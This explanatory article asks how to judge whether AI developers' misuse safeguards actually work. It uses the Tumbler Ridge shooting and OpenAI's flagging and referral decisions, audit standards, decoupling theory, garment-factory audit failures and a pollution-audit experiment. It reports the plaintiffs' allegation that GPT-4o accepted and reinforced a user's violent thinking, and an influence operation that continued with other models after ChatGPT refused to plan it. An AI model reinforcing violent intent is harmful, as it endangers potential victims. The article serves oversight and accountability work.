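# How to tell whether an AI company's misuse prevention works or exists only on paper

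## What separates a safeguard that works from one that exists on paper?

Misuse prevention is everything an AI developer does to stop people from using its models for harm, including cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, covert propaganda and the planning of violence. An AI developer here means a company that trains general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and offers them to the public or to other firms. Its safeguards may be technical, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, or organisational, such as a team that reads suspicious conversations. Developers describe these safeguards in several kinds of published document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A system card, published with a new model, gives the model's test results, known limits and safeguards. A safety framework sets out how the company assesses severe risks and when it adds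 protection.

It is harder to find out whether the safeguards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside checks on the leading developers, notes that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how these companies build, test and protect their systems. This makes paper compliance possible, where a company meets a requirement in its documents but its practice, or the harm the requirement is meant to prevent, doesn't change. The same thing has long happened in factory inspection, where some certified buildings have burned or collapsed.

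### One account, seven steps

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had banned the killer's account for misuse but not told the police. Lawsuits, press reports and a letter from the company to the Canadian government have since revealed much of OpenAI's internal process, and the case involves nearly every safeguard a developer has.

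The sequence starts with the usage policy. OpenAI says it has "zero tolerance" for using its tools to assist violence. The record at this step is the policy's text, date and earlier versions, which anyone can read.

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests or steer the user elsewhere. A refusal is recorded in the conversation, which the developer stores and outsiders normally never see. ChatGPT's replies in this case are in dispute. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column on the litigation, the Korean lawyer Jeong (2026) writes that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI designed GPT-4o in a way that accepted and reinforced violent thinking, and that they are demanding the chat records.

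A separate program, called a classifier, scores conversations for signs of prohibited content and flags those above a set threshold. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning". The log of flags includes only conversations that scored above the threshold, so it cannot show what the classifier missed. Companies can also learn of misuse from user reports, which Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using alongside automatic detection.

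Account monitoring covers a person's whole history and links between accounts, not just one message. Mother Jones (2026) describes extensive activity by the Tumbler Ridge user, including several scenarios involving gun violence. Developers also keep this history and any match they find between a new account and a banned one.

People then read the material, and their review should leave a case file that shows who read what, what they recommended and who decided. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that reviewers had to settle whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. Mother Jones reports that staff debated the referral and company leaders decided that the case fell short of a "credible and imminent" risk. Jeong argues that developers should keep the grounds for such decisions and the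 chain of approval in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

When a developer bans an account, the account's record shows the change in status, the date, the reason and perhaps an appeal. Developers count these bans and publish the totals.

The last step is a report to the authorities, which OpenAI did not make in this case. The company applied its own threshold for reporting threats of violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case exposed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Child sexual abuse material has a more established reporting channel. Developers send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, according to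 its *Trust & transparency* page. NCMEC keeps its own copy of each report, so there is a record outside the developer's control, whereas a decision not to report leaves at most an internal note.

Outsiders can read the start of the sequence and count some events at its end, but the decisions in between are recorded in the developer's logs and case files.

### Disclosure, evaluation, audit and certification

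Information about safeguards reaches the public in four ways, and people often use the words for them loosely.

Disclosure is what a developer publishes about itself, and the developer chooses the contents unless a law prescribes them. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, keeps a "transparency hub" that describes how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026).

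An evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model or a safeguard a set of tasks and scores the results. Developers run evaluations on their own products, and outside research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run others.

An audit has a wider scope. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier audit ("frontier" means at or near the state of the art) as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep access to non-public information, which can include governance records and staff interviews as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence the conclusion deserves. The lowest level matches the best of current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant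 deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Developers now usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, and they can influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what is made public.

Certification reduces all this to a yes or a no. A private body states that a site, product or organisation meets a standard, which suits a buyer with no time to read an audit report. But a certificate can be no better than the standard and the inspection behind it, and it doesn't show the buyer either one.

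Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, so their proposal for outside assessment would enlarge their own field. The confidentiality argument still holds, because publishing exactly how a developer's filters work would help people get round them.

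### Design and operation

Financial auditors have precise terms for the difference between having a rule and the rule working. *AS 2201* is a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. It covers how auditors examine a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Auditors apply two tests to each control that matters.

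A control is effective in design when it would prevent or detect a serious misstatement if operated exactly as written by competent people with the proper authority. It is effective in operation when it runs as designed and the people running it have the authority and competence they need. For example, a rule that every large payment needs a second signature is well designed, but it does not operate effectively if the second manager signs a stack of blank forms each Monday.

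The PCAOB also ranks ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they provide. Asking staff is the weakest, and an auditor may never rely on it alone. Watching staff work is better, inspecting documents is better still, and the strongest test is re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares results. Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the company's books with the same documents and systems that staff use. Two further rules also apply well to AI. A control can count as effective even if it sometimes fails, because no system gives absolute assurance. Auditors also generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than to conclude that it works.

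According to O'Leary, OpenAI's reviewers applied the referral threshold in force at the time and saw no credible and imminent planning. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without ever discussing target, means and timing in a chat. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. If O'Leary is right, the safeguard operated but its design was at fault, at least by the company's later standard.

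The plaintiffs, in complaints that Bond describes, instead allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended alerting the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. That would be a failure of operation that auditors call management override. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department took part in the decision. No court has settled the matter, and, as Jeong points out, no one has established that calling the police would have prevented the killings. The case file could at least show who decided and why, and therefore whether the repair is a better rule or, if the investigators were overruled, protection for the people who apply it.

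### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists have drawn a similar distinction. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many departments, programmes and written procedures that bear little relation to the daily work. They argued that society expects a respectable organisation to have certain structures, so adopting them brings legitimacy, support and resources whether or not they improve the work. But general rules often fit particular tasks badly, so organisations let their activities drift away from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Because close inspection would expose the gap, organisations keep inspection rare or ceremonial and avoid collecting data on results, as when hospitals define their work as treating patients rather than curing them.

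A safeguard can exist only on paper without anyone committing fraud. In their account, the people inside mostly act in good faith and work hard to keep things running, so seeing sincere, busy staff gives a visitor only weak evidence that a safeguard works.

This form is usually called policy–practice decoupling: a policy exists, but the organisation does not carry it out because it lacks the will or the capacity. OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge user is a small-scale example. The ban was meant to shut the user out, and OpenAI had a system for spotting banned people who return, but the user opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered that account only after the killer's name became public. Under the auditors' rule about occasional slips, one miss does not prove that the system fails, and OpenAI has not said how many returning users it catches. In a September 2026 lawsuit,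 British Columbia alleges more broadly that the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that a different gap, means–ends decoupling, had become more common and more consequential. Growing demands for accountability push organisations to follow their policies, but an organisation can follow a policy faithfully and still miss its purpose. Where the relation between means and ends is unclear, Bromley and Powell expected internal structures to grow ever more complicated, reform to become permanent, and resources to drain away from core goals. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) illustrates means–ends decoupling with an example from the accounting scholar Michael Power, in which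 organisations do conduct audits but hand them to special sub-units only loosely connected to their main purpose.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on abuse that the company had detected, describes a user who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations, which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without its help in planning and that the operators had used other AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own machines. The refusal worked as designed but apparently did not stop the operation, and the status reports do not show whether it made the operation slower or clumsier.

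How badly the refusal failed depends on what we take its purpose to be. It succeeded if OpenAI wanted to keep its own model out of the operation's planning, but failed if the aim was to protect the target. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, make a related objection to the concept of decoupling. They argue that ends are a poor fixed point for measuring a gap because they shift and people contest them, and that ineffective means are a technical problem that should not be called decoupling at all. For judging a developer, the name matters much less than their point about remedies, which is that closer monitoring can force a company to carry out its policy but will not fix a policy that was wrong for the task.

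They also see some use in promises a company hasn't yet fulfilled, since critics can hold the company to what it has publicly committed to do. British Columbia is trying to do that with its complaint about undelivered reforms.

### From document to outcome

Both gaps fit on a single chain. A *document* states what should happen. An *activity* is what people and machines then do. An *output* is the countable product of that activity, and an *outcome* is the change in harm out in the world. Policy–practice decoupling breaks the chain after the document, and means–ends decoupling breaks it just before the outcome. Five claims of the sort that developers make fall at different points:

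| Claim | Place on the chain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We have a policy against violent use" | Document | Whether anyone enforces it |
| "We alert the police to credible, imminent threats" | Document, until case files confirm the activity | Which dangerous cases fell below the threshold |
| "Trained staff review flagged accounts" | Activity | Whether they decide correctly, and what never got a flag |
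| "We banned 500 accounts" | Output | Who held the accounts, and whether they came back |
| "Our safeguards prevented attacks" | Outcome | Whether the attackers gave up or used another tool |

The claim about bans deserves the most suspicion, because a large number of bans is easily mistaken for evidence that a safeguard works. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the same months of 2026, more than sixteen times as many. The totals alone can't establish whether misuse grew sharply, detection improved, or the service simply had far more users. The listed grounds for bans also widened from breaches of the usage policy to include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so an unknown share of the bans may have little to do with harm. Successful appeals rose from about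 3% of all appeals to more than 10%, which could mean more mistaken bans or a more generous review.

Counts of reports to the authorities have the same weakness. OpenAI cautions that multiple reports it sends to NCMEC may concern the same user or piece of content. Outsiders would learn more from error rates, such as the share of harmful cases that a safeguard misses, than from totals, though error rates also measure the safeguard rather than the harm.

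Researchers who study corporate responsibility have already run into this problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges scholars to study how companies' social programmes affect society and the environment, rather than whether companies carry them out. This is especially hard for misuse, because a prevented attack leaves little to count and a displaced one happens on somebody else's system. OpenAI learned what had followed its model's refusal only because the operators used ChatGPT to edit their own paperwork. Few developers can count on that kind of luck, so anyone judging their safeguards has to ask what evidence could show the effect on actual misuse.

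## Why did factory audits and certificates miss the dangers they were meant to find?

Clothing brands have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. They publish codes on how suppliers should treat workers, and outsiders want to know whether the suppliers follow them. Most brands rely on social audits, in which a private inspector tours a factory, reads its records and interviews workers to check whether it meets such a code. Some audits lead to a certificate valid for six months to three years. Nobody can easily tell whether an auditor missed something until there is a disaster. After a fire or a collapse, investigators can compare the auditor's report with the building, as they have done several times.

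### Four factories

Ali Enterprises, in Karachi, mostly made cheap jeans for the German retailer KiK. On 20 August 2012 the Italian inspection company RINA certified the factory under SA8000, a standard on wages, working hours, child labour and safety that had a reputation as the strictest in the industry. Three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed at least 262 workers, according to court records cited in *Safety Last*, Pakistan Today's reprint of a December 2012 New York Times investigation. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. Social Accountability International (SAI), the New York non-profit behind SA8000, does not inspect factories itself. An affiliate licenses firms such as RINA, which had passed the job to a Pakistani company, RI&CA, that inspected the plant between 25 June and 5 July.

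The auditors reported several safe, open emergency routes and enough firefighting equipment, according to ECCHR's *OECD complaint against Italian auditor RINA* (2018). ECCHR, a Berlin legal organisation that brought the complaint with the victims' association, says the factory actually had locked doors, blocked routes and one available fire extinguisher, which did not work. It also alleges that RI&CA's staff never entered the building, though Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* describes a visit by two inspectors. Type Investigations, an American newsroom, reports that SAI's own investigation found that the auditors had missed or ignored many obvious dangers, accepted fire-training records that were evidently fake, and counted hundreds fewer workers than the factory employed.

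The cause of the fire is still in doubt. A court convicted two men of arson in 2020, but Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, according to Dawn's *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case* (2026). The cause hardly matters for judging the audit, since people need a way out of a fire whether it is arson or an accident.

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing between 1,130 and 1,138 people, depending on the count. Two of the world's largest inspection firms had audited factories in the building. The Indian subsidiary of the German company TÜV Rheinland audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparels, in June 2012 for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an audit scheme popular with European brands. Its auditors described the building's construction quality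 as good, according to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*.

The French firm Bureau Veritas audited another factory in the building, New Wave, for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. In *Lost in Translation*, an analysis of the lawsuit that followed, Doorey (2025) says that the auditors noted a seventh storey under construction in 2011 and included photographs of illegally built floors. Over two years they also recorded 30 violations of Loblaw's code, including New Wave's failure to produce a licence to operate. The auditors had therefore recorded part of the danger, but Loblaw did nothing about it and followed up on none of the violations.

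In July 2017 a boiler explosion at Multifabs, another garment factory in Bangladesh, killed more than ten people. TÜV Rheinland had also audited this factory, again under the BSCI code. The auditors failed to report a broad range of safety defects, according to *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019), a critical briefing from Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups. Inspectors under the Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement between brands and unions, had already made those defects public. The case is good evidence that the audit was careless, but because the briefing doesn't connect the defects with the boiler, it doesn't establish that a better audit would have prevented the explosion.

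Foxconn's Fu Tai Hua plant in Shenzhen, which makes electronics for Apple, held a certificate for its health and safety management system under the OHSMS 18000 standard. In March 2012, inspectors from the Fair Labor Association found that the plant's safety committee consisted only of managers and had never met. The plant also had no programme for locking machines off during repairs. Brown (2013), a safety inspector, reports these findings in *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits* and criticises the association for taking money from the companies it monitors, including Apple. That funding makes the association's unflattering findings about an Apple supplier more believable. The committee had no operating effectiveness, but its existence on paper was apparently enough for the certificate.

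### Dangers outside the checklist

TÜV Rheinland defends itself over Rana Plaza by saying that nobody had asked it to examine the building's structure. Germany's contact point for the OECD Guidelines, a government office that hears complaints against multinational companies, agreed in 2018 that the audit had not covered the load-bearing structure. TÜV Rheinland's press release *Bangladesh* (2018) presented this as an exoneration. The German economics ministry, which runs the contact point, also acknowledged that factory auditing in the textile industry needs reform, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of social audits*.

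Loblaw made the same argument about Bureau Veritas. Doorey writes that Loblaw could have ordered an audit that covered structural integrity but chose the "basic audit". After the collapse, Loblaw's chairman said that workers had faced an unacceptable risk because the audits did not cover structure.

The industry had been warned in 2005, when the Spectrum Sweater factory in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 64 workers. The owner had added five floors to a four-storey building without permits or engineering plans. European retailers had audited Spectrum repeatedly during the construction, according to Brown. Eight years later, ordinary social audits still did not check whether a building was structurally sound.

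The auditors brought no structural engineer because their contract didn't require them to judge the building. That doesn't explain why TÜV Rheinland's auditors still wrote that its construction was good, which a buyer would take for a finding.

### What an inspector sees in a day or two

Factories usually know when inspectors are coming. An SAI spokesperson acknowledged that the managers of Ali Enterprises had advance notice, according to the socialist newspaper Liberation News, and survivors said workers were coached before the visit and threatened with dismissal if they mentioned unsafe conditions. Factories may also know about unannounced visits in advance. Kishore Sharfudeen, who audited factories in South India for RINA until 2010, told Type Investigations that factories' consultants often arranged the dates of officially unannounced SA8000 visits with the auditors, and a former colleague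 confirmed this.

Coaching is common elsewhere too. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, 23 people from suppliers and brands, and 46 garment workers. One auditor in Thailand and Myanmar said workers would claim they never worked overtime, so the auditor had to ask instead whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday. Managers tell workers that if the audit goes badly, the factory will lose orders and they will lose their jobs. A worker who was being sexually harassed told Human Rights Watch that some colleagues wanted to tell the truth but feared putting others out of work. Some workers also have reason to hide long hours because they need the overtime pay.

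Interviewing workers away from the factory would help, but in a 2020 survey, cited by Human Rights Watch, only 10% of 250 fashion brands reported that their audits included such interviews.

Records are no more reliable than interviews. Sharfudeen found fire-training lists that named workers marked absent that day on the attendance sheets, and time sheets showing eight-hour days at factories where he knew people worked twelve. He eventually decided to accept false books if they at least looked perfect. "If you ask for the real records," he said, "you couldn't pass any factory." Auditors in several Asian countries told Human Rights Watch about consultants who prepare factories for audits by fabricating documents, coaching staff and having someone unlock the doors on the day. SAI conceded in a 2016 guide that auditors' "inability or unwillingness" to recognise double books had damaged the credibility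 of its certificate.

An auditor with enough time might detect some of this by meeting workers at home or comparing different sets of records. But the usual minimum is one auditor for one day in a factory with fewer than 100 workers, and a widely used audit programme allows five auditor-days for sites with more than 2,000. One industry veteran told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Such investigations are rare and expensive, and a supplier comparing quotes has little reason to choose an audit firm that wants three days over one that wants half a day.

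According to Sharfudeen and his colleague, RINA's auditors shortened their visits further by recording too few workers, since the SA8000 rules tie the length of a visit to the size of the workforce. Sharfudeen complained to SAI about this and other practices after RINA dismissed him. SAI had already raised the undercounting with RINA, but in October 2011 it cleared the company of wrongdoing. The fire at Ali Enterprises, where RINA's count was hundreds of workers too low, happened eleven months later. Sharfudeen is not a neutral witness, because RINA dismissed him, and a consultant had accused him of demanding favours from factories. But leaked emails and his colleague support much of his account, and SAI's investigation of the fire found the same undercounting in another country.

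### How findings disappear

An auditor who finds a violation may not be able to report it. An auditor in Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that she submitted a report with more than 20 findings on a factory and her supervisor returned it with nine. The supervisor explained that the client, a Japanese brand, wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor discovered that a factory in Thailand was testing women for pregnancy, and the lead auditor said to put it in an email and leave it out of the report. The brand had paid for that audit too, so having the buyer pay does not remove the pressure.

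Several auditors thought the pressure was worse when the factory chose and paid the auditor. The owner of one auditing firm said that suppliers ask in advance whether an auditor is "strict or flexible" and suggest that 50 or 100 more audits could follow. According to Type Investigations, consultants in India often picked the auditors for the factories they advised, and RINA paid them "marketing fees" of up to 10% of the audit revenue for each client they sent. A consultant who disliked a strict audit could take all those clients to a competitor.

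In Pakistan, public subsidies also rewarded certification. From 2007 the commerce ministry paid up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full sum only if the factory won its certificate. RI&CA's inspections led to 118 certificates in Pakistan between 2007 and 2012, while Bureau Veritas, a larger firm, awarded 46 over a period twice as long. RI&CA may simply have had more customers, so the gap doesn't prove that it was lax, but a firm in its position had a strong incentive to approve factories.

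### Reports that nobody outside can read

Auditing firms normally send their reports only to whoever paid for them. The SA8000 certification scheme publishes the names of certified factories and the firms that certified them, but not the audit reports. Workers therefore cannot point out when a report lists a fire exit that does not exist, and other companies buying from the factory cannot learn from the findings. One auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that if publication were compulsory, the expert's own firm would spend more time checking its findings.

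RINA's conduct after the Karachi fire shows how long the secrecy can last. The company refused to release its audit report, citing legal reasons. ECCHR obtained a copy and showed it to former workers, who said in affidavits that photographs supposedly taken during the audit were at least six years old. When the Italian contact point for the OECD Guidelines tried to settle the complaint, RINA declined to sign the agreement resulting from mediation, according to the OECD. It also refused to let the contact point publish the conciliator's report (Italy National Contact Point, 2020).

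Confidentiality sometimes protects workers too. In July 2025, after researchers reported labour abuses in Pakistan's home textile industry without naming the factories, Social Accountability International's *SAI disclosure re- use of certification scheme at factory* (2025) explained that SAI could not check whether those factories held its certificate, but called the decision to withhold the names understandable. Protecting workers can justify keeping some factories' names out of public reports, but it hardly justifies keeping audit findings from the people who work there.

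### Mistakes that cost the auditor little

Victims of Rana Plaza and their families sued Loblaw and the auditor Bureau Veritas in Ontario. In 2017 a judge dismissed the case as certain to fail and ordered the plaintiffs to pay about 2.3 million Canadian dollars in costs. They had argued that Bureau Veritas was in much the same position as a government building inspector. *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action*, by the auditor's own law firm, Bennett Jones, reports that the judge disagreed because citizens may expect public officials to inspect buildings, but a private company with a limited contract owes them no such service. The appeal court agreed in 2018. It accepted that an auditor might owe workers a duty, but Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* reports that the court limited any such duty to what the auditor had agreed to do.

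The ruling is legally defensible, but it gives an auditing firm a reason to promise as little as possible, because naming fewer dangers in the contract reduces the number the firm can be liable for missing.

Commercial penalties have been mild too. After the fire, SAI stopped RINA from issuing SAI certificates in Pakistan but let it continue everywhere else. The Italian contact point recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture to the victims' families, with no implication of liability.

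### Violations that start with the buyer

Some of the abuses that auditors look for start with decisions made by the company that ordered the audit. When a brand cuts the price it pays or the delivery time it allows, the factory has to make up the difference, often through unpaid or excessive overtime. The auditor from Myanmar said that factory managers blamed brands' tight deadlines for long hours, and that the standard report had no box for anything about the brand. When she added a few lines under "Observations", her supervisor took them out.

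This also helps explain the forged records. If a factory cannot obey the code at the price the brand pays, and will lose the order if it admits this, then keeping two sets of books is the cheapest way to appear to meet both the code and the price. Even a perfect audit doesn't help workers if brands won't pay to fix the problems it finds, and brands are often slow to pay. Transparentem, a labour-rights organisation, found risks of forced labour at eight garment factories in Malaysia and contacted 46 brands that bought from them. Of these, 34 agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight contributed money to refund the recruitment fees that migrant workers had paid.

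### What 16,795 audits show

All this testimony comes from people who chose to talk, and it doesn't show how often audits go wrong or how much difference the auditor makes. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The records came from one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which insisted on anonymity. They counted the violations recorded in areas that the company said its auditors judged the same way everywhere, including child labour, forced labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

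Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, because a strict auditor and a lenient one may have visited factories with different conditions. Their statistical model also accounted for the year, the size of the audit team, the number of earlier audits and conditions in the country. The company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, so changes in the team were close to random. If the number of violations recorded changed when the team did, the most likely reason was the change of team.

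| What changed | Effect on recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer (5.9 instead of 6.5) |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more training courses | About one more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
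| Nobody had announced the visit | Slightly more, but within the range of chance |

Violations also rose with the auditors' years of experience, though by less with each further year. A graduate degree made no measurable difference.

Short and colleagues treat a higher count as the sign of a better audit, which sounds backwards until we consider how a violation gets into the record. It has to exist, the auditor has to notice it, and the auditor then has to report it, so:

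recorded violations = actual violations × share noticed × share reported

Suppose one factory has 20 violations, and its auditor notices ten and reports six. A second factory has ten violations, and a better auditor notices nine and reports them all. The second factory is safer, but its report looks worse. A brand that gives its orders to the factory with the shorter list would choose the less safe one, and would give both factories a reason to prefer the first auditor. The study compares audits of the same factory by different teams, so a drop in the count most likely means that the new team noticed or reported less.

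The count gives each violation equal weight, so a locked exit counts the same as a badly stocked first-aid box. A 7% rise could therefore consist of minor violations. Short and colleagues also note that inexperienced government inspectors tend to cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous.

The result for unannounced visits is surprising, because many auditors complain about advance notice. Leaked dates may partly explain it, and a surprise visit does little to expose false books that a factory keeps ready all year. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

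None of these effects is large enough to explain Ali Enterprises. The study measures how much auditors differ from one another, so it can't show what they all miss. That requires a source other than auditors, and the auditing firm ELEVATE had one in its phone survey of workers. In India, 28% of respondents reported experiencing sexual harassment, but fewer than 1% of ELEVATE's audits there found any inhumane treatment, a category that includes sexual harassment. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, but even if the true rate was a quarter of the survey's figure, almost every sizable factory would have had cases. Auditors found them at fewer than one in a hundred, an error so large that who paid for the audit makes little difference by comparison.

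### The case for audits

Auditing firms and standard setters argue that audits have value, and parts of their defence are sound. ELEVATE says openly that social audits are not designed to detect forced labour or harassment, which is a fair description, though few shoppers who see a brand's pledge would know it. SAI's founder, Alice Tepper Marlin, argued after the Karachi fire that certification sets minimum standards in countries with weak unions and corrupt governments, and that scrapping it could drive orders and jobs out of Pakistan and Bangladesh.

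RINA (2018) maintains that Ali Enterprises met the standard when its auditors visited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire, about two months later. It adds that the accreditation body has since revised the standard, especially on fire safety. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory fire in Karachi, Pakistan* quotes a statement from one of the factory's buyers that an independent firm had audited the plant four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings were left.

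But another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, examined Ali Enterprises for a European clothing company in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, the month in which RI&CA finished its own visit. Shaikh says he found a locked fire exit every time, and that when he raised it, the owners replied that they had an SA8000 certificate and did not care whether he passed or failed them. RINA's certificate dates from August, so the owners may have meant an earlier one or the one they were expecting, or Shaikh may have misremembered. If he is right about the exit, it is hard to believe either the buyer's clean result or RINA's account of a factory that deteriorated after the audit. If RINA is right, a certificate that buyers rely on for years can stop being true within weeks.

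Audits do get some things fixed. *Do Workers Benefit from Ethical Trade?* (Barrientos and Smith, 2007) found that labour codes at suppliers of British companies improved health and safety, working hours and payment of the minimum wage, but had little effect on workers' freedom to join a union or on discrimination. Inspectors can see whether a factory has fire extinguishers, for example, and managers can quickly buy them if it doesn't. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) concludes that codes and monitoring are more likely to be associated with better labour standards under certain conditions.

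In the 16,795 audits, a factory's second audit recorded 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth recorded 2.8 fewer. Part of that decline is probably real improvement, but the counts would also fall if a factory had learned what auditors look for or had hired a good consultant. Separating these explanations requires someone other than the auditors to measure the same thing independently, as economists later did with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

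### Forests, seen from above

Satellites provide such a measurement for palm oil, because they record forest loss whether or not an auditor does. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil certifies plantations through private auditors, much as SA8000 certifies factories. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson and colleagues, 2018) used satellite images of tree cover and fires to compare certified with uncertified plantations from 2001 to 2015. It estimated that certified plantations lost 6.6% of their forest a year, about a third less than the 9.8% they would have lost without certification.

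The certificate changed how its holders behaved, but most of these plantations had little forest left when they joined. By 2015 certified land held less than 1% of the forest remaining inside Indonesia's oil palm plantations. Certification also had no detectable effect on fires or on the clearing of peatland, which releases large amounts of carbon.

The American non-profit MSI Integrity was harsher in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which followed a decade of research on 40 international standard-setting schemes that companies run jointly with civil-society groups or governments. The palm oil roundtable and the Fair Labor Association are both schemes of this kind. MSI Integrity concluded that the schemes' methods for detecting abuses were inadequate, that many of their standards were too narrow to address the causes, and that the affected workers and communities had little say in running the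 schemes. It also found little evidence that the schemes protected those people. This is a weaker criticism than evidence of failure would be, because schemes seldom measure their effect on people's lives, and the palm oil result is a partial counterexample. MSI Integrity still saw some value in the schemes as places where companies and their critics can talk and learn, provided that governments do not treat membership as a substitute for regulation.

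## Which reforms made auditors more truthful and factories safer?

The best evidence on how to repair an audit system comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Four economists worked with the state regulator to change the rules for auditors at a random half of the factories in two industrial regions, and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors under the old rules misreported on a large scale and that most of the false reporting disappeared under the new ones. In Bangladesh, after the collapse of Rana Plaza, brands and unions signed the Bangladesh Accord to address a different problem, getting someone to act on audit findings. The evidence for the Accord is weaker because nobody tested it in an experiment.

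### Audits that cost less than the sampling

Gujarat's High Court ordered the audits in the 1990s, after farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie is a non-profit that funds evaluations of public policy, including the evaluation of these audits. Each factory with high pollution potential had to choose and pay an outside auditor to inspect it every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gas, and sent the readings to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

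The scheme had safeguards against the conflict of interest. Auditing teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their licences every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an auditing firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

None of this produced audits that anyone trusted. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors presumably skipped samples. The regulator thought the reports were wrong and barely looked at them, so the industry went to court to have the audits abolished.

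### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit by a private firm. Most were small or medium-sized textile factories. The researchers applied new rules to the 2009 and 2010 audits of 233 plants and kept the old rules for the other 240.

Plants in the reform group could no longer choose their auditor, and the researchers assigned them one at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. Plants in the control group reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.

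The auditors also knew that someone might repeat their work. Staff from engineering colleges visited a random 20% of the audited sites, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on these "back-checks". The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

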